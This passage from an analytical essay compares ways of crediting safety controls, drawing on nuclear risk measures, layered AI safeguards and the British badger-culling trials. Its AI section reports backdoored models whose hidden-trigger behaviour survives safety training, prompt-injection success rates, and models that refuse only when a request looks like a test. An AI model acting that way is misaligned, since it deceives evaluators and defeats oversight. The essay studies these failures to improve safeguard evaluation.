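The main reply is that the Shapley value assigns credit but doesn't measure what a funder's extra unit of spending adds. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 into a joint project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, they produce 15 units. If she pays for her own project instead, she produces 10 and Bob's money is wasted. She should join, even though her Shapley value would be higher if she didn't. Parfit's second rescue illustrates the same mistake.

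Counterfactual reasoning also gives Alice the right answer if Bob has committed to a separate project, since her $1,000 would then achieve nothing in the joint one. The donors in Sempere's example go wrong only because each compares two plans for both donors by the credit one donor would get. If they can coordinate, they should compare the totals of 15 and 20, which doesn't require dividing either one.

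Sempere also makes a more general argument, with an informal proof, that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, they will also maximise the total benefit per dollar. The firm's controls are a counterexample if the firm calculates the shares as in the table above. Suppose one team runs X, and a second team has the budget for either Z or a control W that would prevent 60 incidents on route B. The second team's share would be 90 with Z and 60 with W, so it chooses Z, and the firm prevents 270 incidents. With X and W, the firm would have prevented 300. The second team would have chosen W if it had compared marginal contributions, which are 30 for Z and 60 for W.

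One can repair the calculation by accounting for what the second team would do on its own, as Sempere does in his examples about charities that attract or displace other funders. Working alone, this team would choose Z and prevent 150 incidents. Alongside X, it adds 60 if it runs W and 30 if it runs Z. Its share is the average of the 150 it would prevent alone and the number it adds to X, which is 105 for W and 90 for Z, so it chooses W. But to calculate these shares, the firm must know that X and W together prevent 300 incidents and that X and Z prevent 270, and it could choose W by comparing those totals without calculating shares at all.

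The Shapley value is still useful for the bonuses discussed earlier. Bonuses based on marginal contributions would credit the teams behind X and Z with preventing only 120 + 30 = 150 of the 270 incidents they prevented together, while the Shapley values of 180 and 90 account for all 270.

But the split can be unfair to a team if the firm groups its controls arbitrarily. Suppose Z consists of a sensor and a repair crew, and neither works without the other. If the firm counts them as separate controls, there are six orders instead of two, and the shares become 200 for X and 35 each for the sensor and the crew. Z's combined share falls from 90 to 70, although nothing has changed on route A.

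Sempere acknowledges this problem with an invented example. An Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that sends reminders adds another 500,000 for $100,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies that are all needed, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. In both cases, a donor who pays for the reminders gets 500,000 extra vaccinations at $0.20 each.

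### When nobody knows the marginal contribution

Advice to use marginal contributions is little help to someone who cannot find out what they are. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that this is often the case. They criticise charity evaluators for "myopic marginalism", which is predicting the benefit of the next dollar from the benefit of past dollars. This works for bed nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when benefits are lumpy, arriving all at once after enough people have contributed.

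In the simplest example, a farmer needs to move a rock that is too heavy for one person but not for two. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who assumed the second would also achieve nothing would never hire anyone.

The more important examples are harmful social customs. Footbinding in China lasted for about a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first families to abandon such a custom may suffer because their daughters find it harder to marry. But the family that makes the minority large enough sets off a change that benefits everyone. Campaigners usually cannot tell in advance how many families are needed, and past cases are a poor guide because they are few and conditions differ from place to place.

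Côté and Steuwer think that the Shapley value could in principle deal with lumpy benefits, but that campaigners can't calculate it because they don't know what every possible group of supporters would achieve. The objection therefore counts against the Shapley value at least as much as against marginal contributions. Even the farmer doesn't need the Shapley value. Once she knows that the job takes two people, she can compare the value of a cleared field with the cost of two workers, without deciding how much of the work each did.

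Past results can mislead the firm too, as with the alarm that prevents nothing until the firm hires someone to respond to it. But unlike a campaigner, the firm can often measure a control's marginal contribution directly. If it has both X and Z, it can switch off Z at a random half of its sites and compare the results with those at the other half.

To calculate the Shapley value, the firm would also have to learn what Z does without X. That would mean switching off X at some sites, which would allow extra incidents at a firm-wide rate of 120 a year, only to divide the credit. The problem gets worse with more controls. An evaluator can find the marginal contribution of one control among ten by comparing two combinations, but an exact Shapley value can require results for all 1,024. Sempere points out that sampling can approximate the value. This saves computing time, but the evaluator still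 has to know or assume the effects of the sampled combinations.

If the firm can't run a trial, it may still be able to put limits on the marginal contribution. Suppose it knows that X alone prevents 240 of the 300 incidents on route A and Z alone prevents 150, but doesn't know how much they overlap. As long as neither makes the other work better or worse, together they prevent between 240 and 300, so Z adds between 0 and 60 to X. W prevents 60, so the firm should prefer it to Z at the same cost. Z's Shapley value is between 75 and 105, depending on the overlap, so a firm that compared Shapley values would choose Z however much it overlapped with X.

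Limits like these are much less useful to a campaign against a social custom, where one more supporter could achieve nothing or end the custom. Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators should admit that they often cannot identify the best charities as precisely as they would like. They also warn that a method that misses lumpy benefits will make such a campaign look ineffective whether or not it is. A firm should be similarly careful with a control that works only after most of its sites have adopted it, because a trial at a few sites could find no effect even if adopting it everywhere would prevent many incidents.

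## Ranking controls that back each other up

Some controls overlap on purpose. An engineer adds a backup pump to a cooling system, for example, because the main pump will occasionally fail. A trial is little help in judging the two pumps, because a nuclear plant could run for centuries without the accident they are meant to prevent. Nuclear engineers instead use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and adds up how often each is expected to occur. From this model they calculate importance measures, which rank components by how much the risk depends on them.

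### Gains from improvement and losses from removal

Let R be the present risk, R+ the risk if a given control has failed, and R− the risk if it never fails. Three common measures are:

Birnbaum importance = R+ − R−

Fussell–Vesely importance = (R − R−) ÷ R

risk achievement worth = R+ ÷ R

Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature doesn't always define such measures consistently, so it is worth checking which formula an analyst used.

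Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once a year. The main pump then fails with probability 0.01 and the backup with probability 0.1, and an accident follows if both fail. An unrelated route adds 0.004 accidents a year. The present risk is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.004 = 0.005, or one accident every 200 years. (Real plants are much safer than this.)

| | Main pump | Backup pump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.1 |
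| Risk if it has failed (R+) | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| Risk if it never fails (R−) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Risk achievement worth | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Marginal contribution (R+ − R) | 0.099 | 0.009 |

The two pumps have the same Fussell–Vesely importance because one perfect pump is enough, so making either one perfect would remove the same 0.001 accidents a year. But losing the main pump would leave the plant relying on a backup that fails one time in ten, while losing the backup would leave it relying on a main pump that fails one time in 100.

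A little algebra shows how the two rankings come apart. If p is the control's probability of failure, the present risk is p × R+ plus (1 − p) × R−. It follows that:

gain from making the control perfect = p × Birnbaum importance

loss from removing the control = (1 − p) × Birnbaum importance

The loss is therefore (1 − p) ÷ p times the gain, or 99 times for the main pump and nine times for the backup. Improving a very reliable control can bring only a small gain even when losing it would greatly increase the risk, so a small gain is no reason to neglect it.

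*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need maintenance and reliability checks, and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth is R ÷ R− and always gives the same ranking as Fussell–Vesely. If the plant can afford to halve the failure probability of one pump, either upgrade prevents 0.0005 accidents a year, so it should choose the cheaper one. If it has to take one pump out of service for a month, it should much prefer to take out the backup, because a month without the main pump adds 11 times as much risk. The pumps' Shapley values, about 0.54 and 0.45 accidents a year, don't help with either decision, although *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) connected reliability measures with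 game-theoretic values.

Because risk achievement worth is a ratio, it can change for reasons unrelated to the control. If the plant eliminated the unrelated route, the backup's risk achievement worth would rise from 2.8 to 10, yet removing the backup would still add the same 0.009 accidents a year. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) also point out in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* that the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ p. The backup could never score above 10, however much the plant depended on it, because the present risk already includes its failing one time in ten.

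Vrbanić and colleagues use the ratio to compare two ways of halving a risk. A facility has a single layer of protection that fails 10% of the time. It can add a second layer that fails half the time, or improve the first layer to fail only 5% of the time. Both plans reduce the probability of an accident to 5%. The first layer's risk achievement worth stays at 10 under the first plan but doubles to 20 under the second. They take this increase as a sign that the facility now relies too heavily on one component.

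They are right to prefer the second layer, other things being equal, but the doubling is a slightly misleading way to show it. Losing the only layer makes an accident certain both before and after the improvement, so the ratio doubled only because the present risk halved. The advantage of the second layer is that if the first fails, the chance of an accident is 50% instead of 100%. This matters most when the facility isn't sure of its estimate for the first layer. If the improved layer still fails 10% of the time, the facility has gained nothing, whereas adding a second layer halves the risk whatever the first layer's failure rate is, provided the two fail independently.

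### Thresholds in US nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) lets plants use importance measures to decide which equipment needs the strictest requirements. A plant that chooses this option sorts its equipment by safety significance, which determines how much assurance the plant must provide, beyond ordinary industrial practice, that the equipment will work.

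A 2005 guideline from NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, gives the usual thresholds. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if it exceeds any one of these:

- a total Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.005, meaning that a perfect version would cut the risk by 0.5%
- a risk achievement worth of 2, meaning that losing the component would double the risk
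- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several components at once.

In the guideline's worked example, valve A has two companions, B and C. No failure of A alone would raise the risk to more than 1.7 times its present level, so A falls below the second threshold. But its Fussell–Vesely values add up to 0.0108, about half of which comes from failures that A shares with B or C. The failure of all three valves together would also raise the risk to 54 times its present level. All three valves therefore become candidates.

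A component that scores below every threshold may still be subject to the strict requirements. Analysts first rerun the model with high and low values for human error and for common-cause failures, and with no equipment out for maintenance, to see whether the low score depended on those assumptions. An expert panel then reviews the result.

One large risk can make controls on other risks look unimportant. If the unrelated route in the pump example added 0.199 accidents a year instead of 0.004, the main pump would have a Fussell–Vesely importance of exactly 0.005 and a risk achievement worth of about 1.5. It would exceed neither threshold, although it would still prevent 0.099 accidents a year. When a pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates a plant's risk, NEI also recommends calculating the measures a second time without flooding.

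The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), were sceptical of thresholds well before the rule. Their *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) describes the choice of criteria as somewhat arbitrary and their relation to accident frequency as unknown. Some plants at the time used the same thresholds of 0.005 and 2 but required a component to exceed both, unless it scored very high on one. The committee preferred to calculate how a decision would change the frequency of accidents, but accepted importance measures where this is hard, such as when nobody knows how much less reliable a valve would become with fewer inspections.

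ACRS also warned that components that look unimportant individually may matter as a group. In the pump example, if the plant cut back maintenance on one pump and its failure probability doubled, the risk would rise by 0.001 accidents a year. Doing the same to both would raise it by 0.003, because the chance of losing both pumps would quadruple. Some plants had avoided this problem by protecting whole sets of components that are together enough to prevent an accident. The committee thought this approach might have advantages. It is similar to testing whether whole packages of controls are necessary, and neither method measures what each component adds.

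More recent proposals are closer to the committee's preference. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a draft rule of July 2026 would let plants use their risk models when deciding whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval. A plant could show that the change adds no more than minimal risk by using the estimated frequencies of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material, along with safety margins and the other layers of protection. The NRC hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

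### One fault that defeats every layer

The pump calculation multiplied 0.01 by 0.1, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000 when the plant needs it, the risk from losing normal cooling roughly doubles, from 0.001 to 0.002 accidents a year. This shared fault is a tenth as likely as a main pump failure, but it adds as much risk as both pumps failing independently. Its risk achievement worth is about 167, far above the threshold of 20.

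Shared faults also reduce the benefit of adding more layers. Suppose each inspection in a series misses 10% of dangerous defects. If the inspections are independent, two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%, so the third cuts the remaining risk by 90%. Now suppose that 2% of defects are of a kind that none of the inspections can detect, and that the inspections work as before on the other 98%. Two inspections then miss about 3% of defects and three miss about 2.1%, so the third cuts the remaining risk by only about 30%.

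| Layers | Missed, if independent | Missed, with the shared fault | Reduction from the last layer, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 88% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 4% |

With the shared fault, the third layer cuts the remaining risk by only 30%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 2%. A manager with three layers would do far better to work on the shared fault, because halving it would cut the remaining risk by 48%, while a fourth layer would cut it by 4%.

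However, the third layer's absolute contribution hardly changes, from nine defects caught per 1,000 if the layers are independent to 8.8 if they aren't. Someone who assumed independence would therefore estimate the layer's value about right, but the remaining risk would be 21 times what they expected. If the third layer was worth buying to catch nine defects, it is still worth buying. The mistake does harm when the organisation takes a greater risk because it believes that only one defect in 1,000 gets through.

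The third layer's contribution depends somewhat on how the evaluator measured the 10% miss rate. In the table, each layer misses 10% of the defects it can detect, and so 11.8% of all defects once the undetectable ones are counted. If 10% is instead the miss rate over all defects, each layer catches more of the detectable ones, and the third layer cuts the remaining risk by 23%.

Testing each layer separately cannot reveal the shared fault. An evaluator who measured a miss rate of 11.8% for each of three layers and multiplied the rates would expect 0.16% of defects to get past all three, but the real figure is 2.1%. To measure it, the evaluator has to pass the same defects through every layer and count those that all three miss. The sample must also include the kind of defect that causes the shared fault, which is difficult if nobody has thought of it yet. This is perhaps why NEI asks analysts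 to consider adding a common-cause failure to a component's model if they find none there.

### Layered safeguards on AI models

Companies that develop AI models now use layers too, under the name defence-in-depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe three technical layers in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, add filters that check its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it after release. The update reasonably claims that every current technique is flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on how often the same attack or fault defeats several layers.

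Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and a developer would be better off with a single technique that fails one time in 100.

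To judge where real techniques fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compare seven ways of training or building safe AI systems against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The three techniques that are cheapest to use have very similar weaknesses. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly; a variant in which another AI system does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The second and third have the same six failure modes, and the first has five of these six. For example, all three may fail if a model learns early to behave well only while in training, or if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Adding one of these techniques to another may therefore provide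 little extra protection, like adding a pump that runs off the same power supply.

Other combinations look better in theory, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may discover that one of them is deceptive. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that a model uses to represent concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training. They accept that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine it with current training methods.

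Their comparison helps identify which layers might fail together, but it can't give any layer's marginal contribution. A yes-or-no table doesn't show how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails when the condition holds. Two techniques that share six unlikely conditions may be more independent than two that share one likely condition. One of the seven failure modes, that developers may be unwilling to pay for a technique, differs from the others because it limits coverage. The technique could still have high efficacy where developers do use it.

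Some of the judgments are uncertain even as yes-or-no answers. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion as failure modes in their table but treat both as possible in their discussion. They call the whole analysis exploratory and expect new evidence to change it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others of models that produce undesirable behaviour only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Three standard techniques, used together, could fail to remove the behaviour. The study shows that common-cause failures are possible, but not how often they occur in models that developers release.

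Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often to one that fails less often but in the same cases as existing techniques. For example, suppose an existing filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a filter that misses only 5%, all of which the existing filter also misses, would let 5% of attacks through. Adding one that misses 40%, independently of the existing filter, would let 4% through. A developer who tested the two candidates separately would wrongly choose the first, because it misses fewer attacks on its own.

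### From a test score to a fall in harm

To find out what a safeguard adds, a developer has to test the same model with and without it, keeping the other safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues report published success rates for prompt injection, in which attackers use specially designed inputs to get around safeguards, on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell over this period, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The models differed in many ways besides their safeguards, so the fall doesn't measure the marginal contribution of any one safeguard.

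Suppose a developer does run the right comparison, using 1,000 known attacks. 
Of these, 200 succeed without a new filter and 20 succeed with it. The filter cut successful attacks in the test by 90%, which is good evidence that it adds something to the other safeguards. But a successful attack is an intermediate outcome, and the harm the developer wants to prevent could fall by much less than 90%.

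The formula for the ceiling shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the target outcome is the cost of one type of fraud, and criminals use AI in 30% of it. Half of that 30% involves models that have the filter. The filter stops 40% of that fraud, rather than 90%, because real attackers don't limit themselves to the attacks in the test. Fraud then falls by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%. These inputs are invented, but a developer who wants to claim a reduction in harm needs an estimate of each.

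Both coverage and efficacy are likely to be lower than a developer's own tests suggest. A filter that one company runs on its own service doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify outside their developer's control. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Efficacy suffers because attackers look for whatever a safeguard misses. In one study open to the public, participants found more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. Failure probabilities from a fixed test are therefore much less dependable for AI safeguards than for cooling systems, whose pumps don't become more likely to fail because someone has studied them.

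Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second edition of the safety report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. This is mainly a problem for safeguards that developers train into the model. If a model refuses a dangerous request only when the request looks like a test, the refusal counts towards the score without preventing any harm. A separate filter that blocks requests is less affected, though the attacks it faces in practice may still differ from those in the test.

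The baseline is also uncertain. For scams, blackmail and similar crimes involving AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues report that the harms are well documented but that data on how common and severe they are is limited. For rarer and more serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, a developer could wait years without seeing a case, with or without the safeguard. The pumps pose the same problem, except that engineers have long records of how often pumps fail.

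A developer can still learn a good deal about overlap from ordinary use. If it records every layer's verdict on every request, including requests that another layer has already blocked, it can count the harmful requests that each layer catches and the others miss. That count estimates how many more harmful requests would get through if the developer removed the layer and attackers didn't change their behaviour. The count leaves out requests that every layer missed, which are the ones a shared fault lets through.

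## Checking whether the risk moves elsewhere

A control can stop an incident in one place and cause another somewhere else. Evaluators call this displacement, and they have to subtract it from the control's contribution.

Control X blocks 120 incidents a year on route A. Suppose that 25% of these reappear by route B. Route A then falls from 300 incidents to 180, but route B rises from 500 to 530, so the firm has 910 incidents instead of 880. The marginal contribution of X is 90. In general:

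net contribution = incidents blocked × (1 − fraction displaced)

If the fraction is more than one, the control adds to the harm. The fraction can also be negative, because some controls prevent incidents on routes they weren't meant to affect. The formula gives every incident equal weight. If an incident on route B did four times as much damage as one on route A, the 30 displaced incidents would cancel the whole benefit of X.

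Displacement also makes X and Y more useful to each other, even though they act on different routes. Control Y prevents 30% of the incidents on route B, and we assume it also prevents 30% of the displaced ones. The firm would have 850 incidents with Y alone and 751 with both controls, so X prevents 99 incidents with Y in place, compared with 90 without it.

An evaluator who looks only at route A will miss all of this. Displacement can also distort a randomised trial. Suppose two groups of sites would each have 100 incidents without X. X stops 40 in one group, but 10 of these move to the other, leaving 60 incidents in the first group and 110 in the second. An evaluator comparing the groups would conclude that X prevents 50 incidents, although the total has fallen by only 30. The evaluator therefore has to count incidents everywhere they could plausibly move, for long enough that they would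 have had time to move.

### Opponents, users and risk compensation

Harm often moves because someone is trying to cause it. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. How much of the harm moves depends on how good that person's next option is. A burglar who finds one door locked will probably try the next house if it is ten metres away, but may give up if it is ten kilometres away.

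When a control restricts something, people who want it may also find a substitute. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed the pills to make them harder to abuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimates that many users switched to heroin and that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death. If so, the fraction displaced was about one. An evaluator who counted only deaths from prescription opioids would have judged the change a success.

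A third possibility is risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had cancelled the benefit of the safety features that US regulators began to require in cars in the 1960s. He used data from before the rules to predict what the death rate would have been without them, and found that the actual rate was no lower overall. In his account, occupants were more likely to survive a crash, but drivers took more risks, partly at the expense of pedestrians.

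Suppose 10,000 car occupants and 2,000 pedestrians and cyclists would die each year if nobody wore a seat belt. If everyone wears one and belts prevent 45% of occupant deaths, total deaths fall from 12,000 to 7,500. If drivers also have 10% more crashes of every kind, deaths fall only to 8,250, so risk compensation removes a sixth of the benefit. Drivers would need to have 60% more crashes to remove all of it. But few American drivers wore belts when Peltzman was writing, so a much smaller change in driving could have cancelled the benefit then.

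NHTSA compares people in similar crashes, so its method would not detect an increase in crashes caused by seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) avoids this problem by studying total traffic deaths in US states as belt use rose. It finds that belts reduce total deaths, though by less than NHTSA's figures imply, and finds no significant evidence that belts make people drive less carefully. Drivers may still take somewhat more risk when belted, but this seems unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of seat belts.

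### Culling badgers to protect cattle

Harm can also move without anyone intending it to, as a British trial of badger culling suggests. Badgers carry the bacterium that causes tuberculosis (TB) in cattle. An outbreak in a herd, which officials call a breakdown, can lead to movement restrictions, repeated testing and compulsory slaughter. Vial and Donnelly report in *Localized reactive badger culling increases risk of bovine tuberculosis* that the authorities culled more than 20,000 badgers between 1975 and 1997, while cattle TB increased substantially in parts of the country. TB might have increased even more without culling, so the increase doesn't show that culling failed.

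The government therefore launched the Randomised Badger Culling Trial in 1998. As Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010) explain in *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling*, the researchers chose 30 areas of about 100 km² each, in parts of England with a lot of cattle TB, and arranged them in ten sets of three. They randomly assigned one area in each set to each of these policies:

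- proactive culling, in which staff trapped and shot badgers across the whole area about once a year
- reactive culling, in which they killed badgers only on and around farms that had had a breakdown
- no culling.

Ministers suspended reactive culling early, in 2003, after an interim analysis found more breakdowns in the reactive areas than in the areas without culling. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fourth Report* of 2008 gives the estimated increase as 27%. Sir David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the trial of reactive culling had been too short for firm conclusions. Vial and Donnelly's later study of 1,208 herds also linked reactive culling to a higher risk for nearby herds, but the study was not randomised.

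Proactive culling continued until 2005. During the trial, herds inside the culled areas had 23.2% fewer confirmed breakdowns than herds in the areas without culling (95% confidence interval 12.4% to 32.7% fewer). Herds up to 2 km outside the culled areas had 24.5% more breakdowns than herds around the areas without culling, though the confidence interval only just includes zero (0.6% fewer to 56.0% more). These estimates use the government's records of where each herd was. With the trial's own records, the increase outside was 35.3% and statistically significant, according to *Detailed Responses to King et al (2007)*, a submission to the committee by the scientists who ran the trial.

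The researchers explain this by a change in the surviving badgers' behaviour, which they call perturbation. Badgers live in groups that keep to their own territories. When a cull breaks up these groups, survivors range more widely and other badgers move in from outside, so each infected badger may come into contact with more badgers and herds. Proactive culling removed about 70% of the badgers inside an area, which was apparently enough to outweigh the extra movement. On the land outside, badgers were still numerous and ranged more widely.

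As a rough illustration, suppose contact with cattle is proportional to the number of badgers multiplied by the number of farms each one visits. If a cull removes 70% of badgers and the rest visit twice as many farms, contact falls by 40%. If it removes only 20% and the rest still visit twice as many farms, contact rises by 60%. This would explain why reactive culling, which removed fewer badgers, could make things worse.

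Good evidence supports parts of this account. The researchers looked at cattle TB just outside the culled areas because they had already seen badgers ranging more widely there. They also found that after culling, infection became more common among badgers and less clustered in both badgers and cattle. King at first called perturbation a plausible explanation but was not fully persuaded. In December 2007, after meeting the researchers, he accepted that culling had these effects on badgers.

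### Why the size of the area matters

A 23% fall inside and a 25% rise outside can add up to a benefit or a loss, depending on how much land is in each place. Suppose the culled area is a circle with radius r in kilometres, and herds are spread evenly. Then:

culled area = πr²

area of the 2 km ring = π(r + 2)² − πr² = 4π(r + 1)

net change = (24.5% × ring − 23.2% × culled area) ÷ (ring + culled area)

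A circle of 100 km² has a radius of 5.64 km, and the ring around it covers 83.5 km². The net change is (20.4 − 23.2) ÷ 183.5, a fall of about 1.5%. The researchers calculated that, across the ten areas over five years, culling prevented 116 breakdowns inside and added 102 outside, a net reduction of 14. An evaluator who counted only breakdowns inside the culled areas would have credited culling with eight times its actual contribution.

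| Culled area | Ring | Ring as a share of all affected land | Net change in breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 48 km² | 66% | +8.2% |
| 100 km² | 83 km² | 45% | −1.5% |
| 400 km² | 154 km² | 28% | −9.9% |
| 1,000 km² | 237 km² | 19% | −14.1% |

The ring's area grows more slowly than the circle's, so culls over larger areas have a better net effect. The break-even point is about 80 km². These figures depend on the effects seen in 100 km² areas being the same at other sizes, and they leave out the uncertainty in both estimates. The committee reports that a cull would have to cover at least 455 km² to give 95% confidence of a net benefit, or 265 km² if the benefit is greater towards the centre. A coast, a large river or a motorway along the edge could reduce the harm outside by making it harder for badgers to cross.

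The measured net effect also depends on how long the study runs. Jenkins and colleagues continued to count breakdowns after culling ended and found that the benefit inside the areas grew at first, while the harm outside disappeared. For a circular cull of 150 km², they calculate that five years of culling prevents 17.4 breakdowns inside and adds 12.1 outside, for a net gain of 5.3. Another 17.3 are prevented in the next two and a half years, so more than three-quarters of the net benefit comes after culling has stopped. When they included these later years, the break-even size fell from about 80 km² to 17 km², and the size needed for a statistically significant benefit fell to 141 km².

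Even this follow-up may have been too short. Jenkins and colleagues could no longer detect a benefit three years after the trial period. *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) cites a later analysis of data up to 2013, which found that benefits inside the areas lasted until the end of the data, more than six years after the trial period.

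### Two official readings of the trial

The Independent Scientific Group, which designed and oversaw the trial, published its final report in June 2007. The British Ecological Society's *Badger Culling and Bovine TB* quotes its conclusion that culling "can make no meaningful contribution to cattle TB control in Britain". The group estimated that badgers were responsible for only 30% to 40% of breakdowns, and thought stricter controls on cattle alone could reverse the rise in TB. It also thought farmers were unlikely to manage the large, coordinated and sustained culls needed for a benefit.

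King reviewed the same evidence with five other experts and made the opposite recommendation. According to the Society's *Chief Science Adviser*, he concluded that removing badgers was the best option then available for reducing infection in wildlife, and set a minimum area of 100 km². The group's former members replied that 100 km² was too small for confidence in any overall benefit. By December, King (2007) had written to the committee, in *Badgers and Bovine TB Report*, that 265 km² was the minimum for 95% confidence. He and the group agreed that a cull should last at least four years.

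They still disagreed about the first year. King wanted to leave out breakdowns between the first and second culls, because some of those herds had probably caught TB before the culling began. Excluding them changes the estimates to a 27% fall inside the cull area and a 20% rise outside it. For a 100 km² cull, the net fall becomes about 5.6% instead of 1.5%. When a benefit and a harm almost cancel, a modest change to either can have a large effect on the net result.

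The group had good reason to include the first year. Every cull has a first year, and the harm outside may be greatest then, when many badgers have survived and their groups have just broken up. But King was right that the group's conclusion depended on cost and practicality as well as the effect on TB, and he had left those for officials to assess. Later figures from Jenkins and colleagues support the group on cost. In their estimate, a 150 km² cull would save about £610,000 by preventing 22.6 breakdowns but would cost £1.35 million to £2.14 million, depending on the method.

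### Reanalyses and present policy

The government decided against culling in England in 2008, but from 2013 it licensed culls run by the farming industry. In *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024) report that these culls had killed around 230,000 badgers by 2024, and argue that the original trial never provided good evidence that culling works.

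The main analysis has only 20 data points, one for each of the ten proactive areas and ten comparison areas, and the original statistical model estimated 13 quantities from them. Torgerson and colleagues think this model was too complex for so little data. They also object to its implication that an area with twice as many herds would have no more breakdowns. When they assume instead that breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of herds, the estimated benefit inside the proactive areas shrinks from 18.7% to 13.6% and is no longer statistically significant. Both figures use data up to September 2005, so they differ from the 23.2% for the whole trial. Simpler models that leave out the sets of three show no effect.

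The objection about herd numbers is weaker than it looks, because the original model also includes the number of breakdowns in the three years before the trial, which tends to be higher where there are more herds. The interval around the 13.6% estimate runs from a fall of 31% to a rise of 9%, so the estimate does not show that culling has no effect. Leaving out the sets of three is also questionable, because the researchers randomised within each set. But the small number of areas is a problem, because it makes the result depend too much on the choice of model.

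Mills and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original analyses, reanalysed the same data in several ways. Their preferred models gave a probability of 91.2% to 99.5% that culling had reduced breakdowns inside the areas. In a companion paper, they found that culling had probably increased breakdowns outside the areas during the trial, with negligible effects there afterwards. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, replied that five of the eight models used to calculate the probabilities in each paper contained errors. They report that correcting one of these models reduces the estimated increase outside the areas from 26.6% to 9.7%.

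The choice of model makes little difference to the estimated net effect of a 100 km² cull. With the data to September 2005, the original model estimates an 18.7% fall inside the culled area and a 28.8% rise outside it, a net rise of about 3%. The version that assumes breakdowns are proportional to herds estimates a 13.6% fall inside and a 9.8% rise outside, a net fall of about 3%. Neither net change is clearly different from zero. For a 400 km² cull, the same estimates give net falls of about 5% and 7% respectively.

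Torgerson and colleagues' more serious objection is that the benefits appear only in confirmed breakdowns, where a post-mortem found signs of TB or a laboratory grew the bacterium. Neither the original analysis nor the later ones found an effect when counting all breakdowns, including those in which cattle failed the skin test but nobody confirmed the infection. Torgerson and colleagues argue that the unconfirmed herds were infected too, because the skin test almost never gives a false positive, while post-mortems miss many cases. If they are right about the tests, confirmed breakdowns are an incomplete measure of the harm that culling was supposed to reduce.

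The industry-led culls cannot resolve the dispute, because they were not randomised and other measures changed at the same time. Mills and colleagues cite three analyses that found less TB in the culled areas and one that did not. Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for the government in *Bovine TB strategy review update*. According to Farmers Weekly's *Bovine TB*, Godfray says it is impossible to separate the effect of culling from that of the extra cattle testing introduced alongside it, but he thinks it reasonable to assume that culling has had some benefit.

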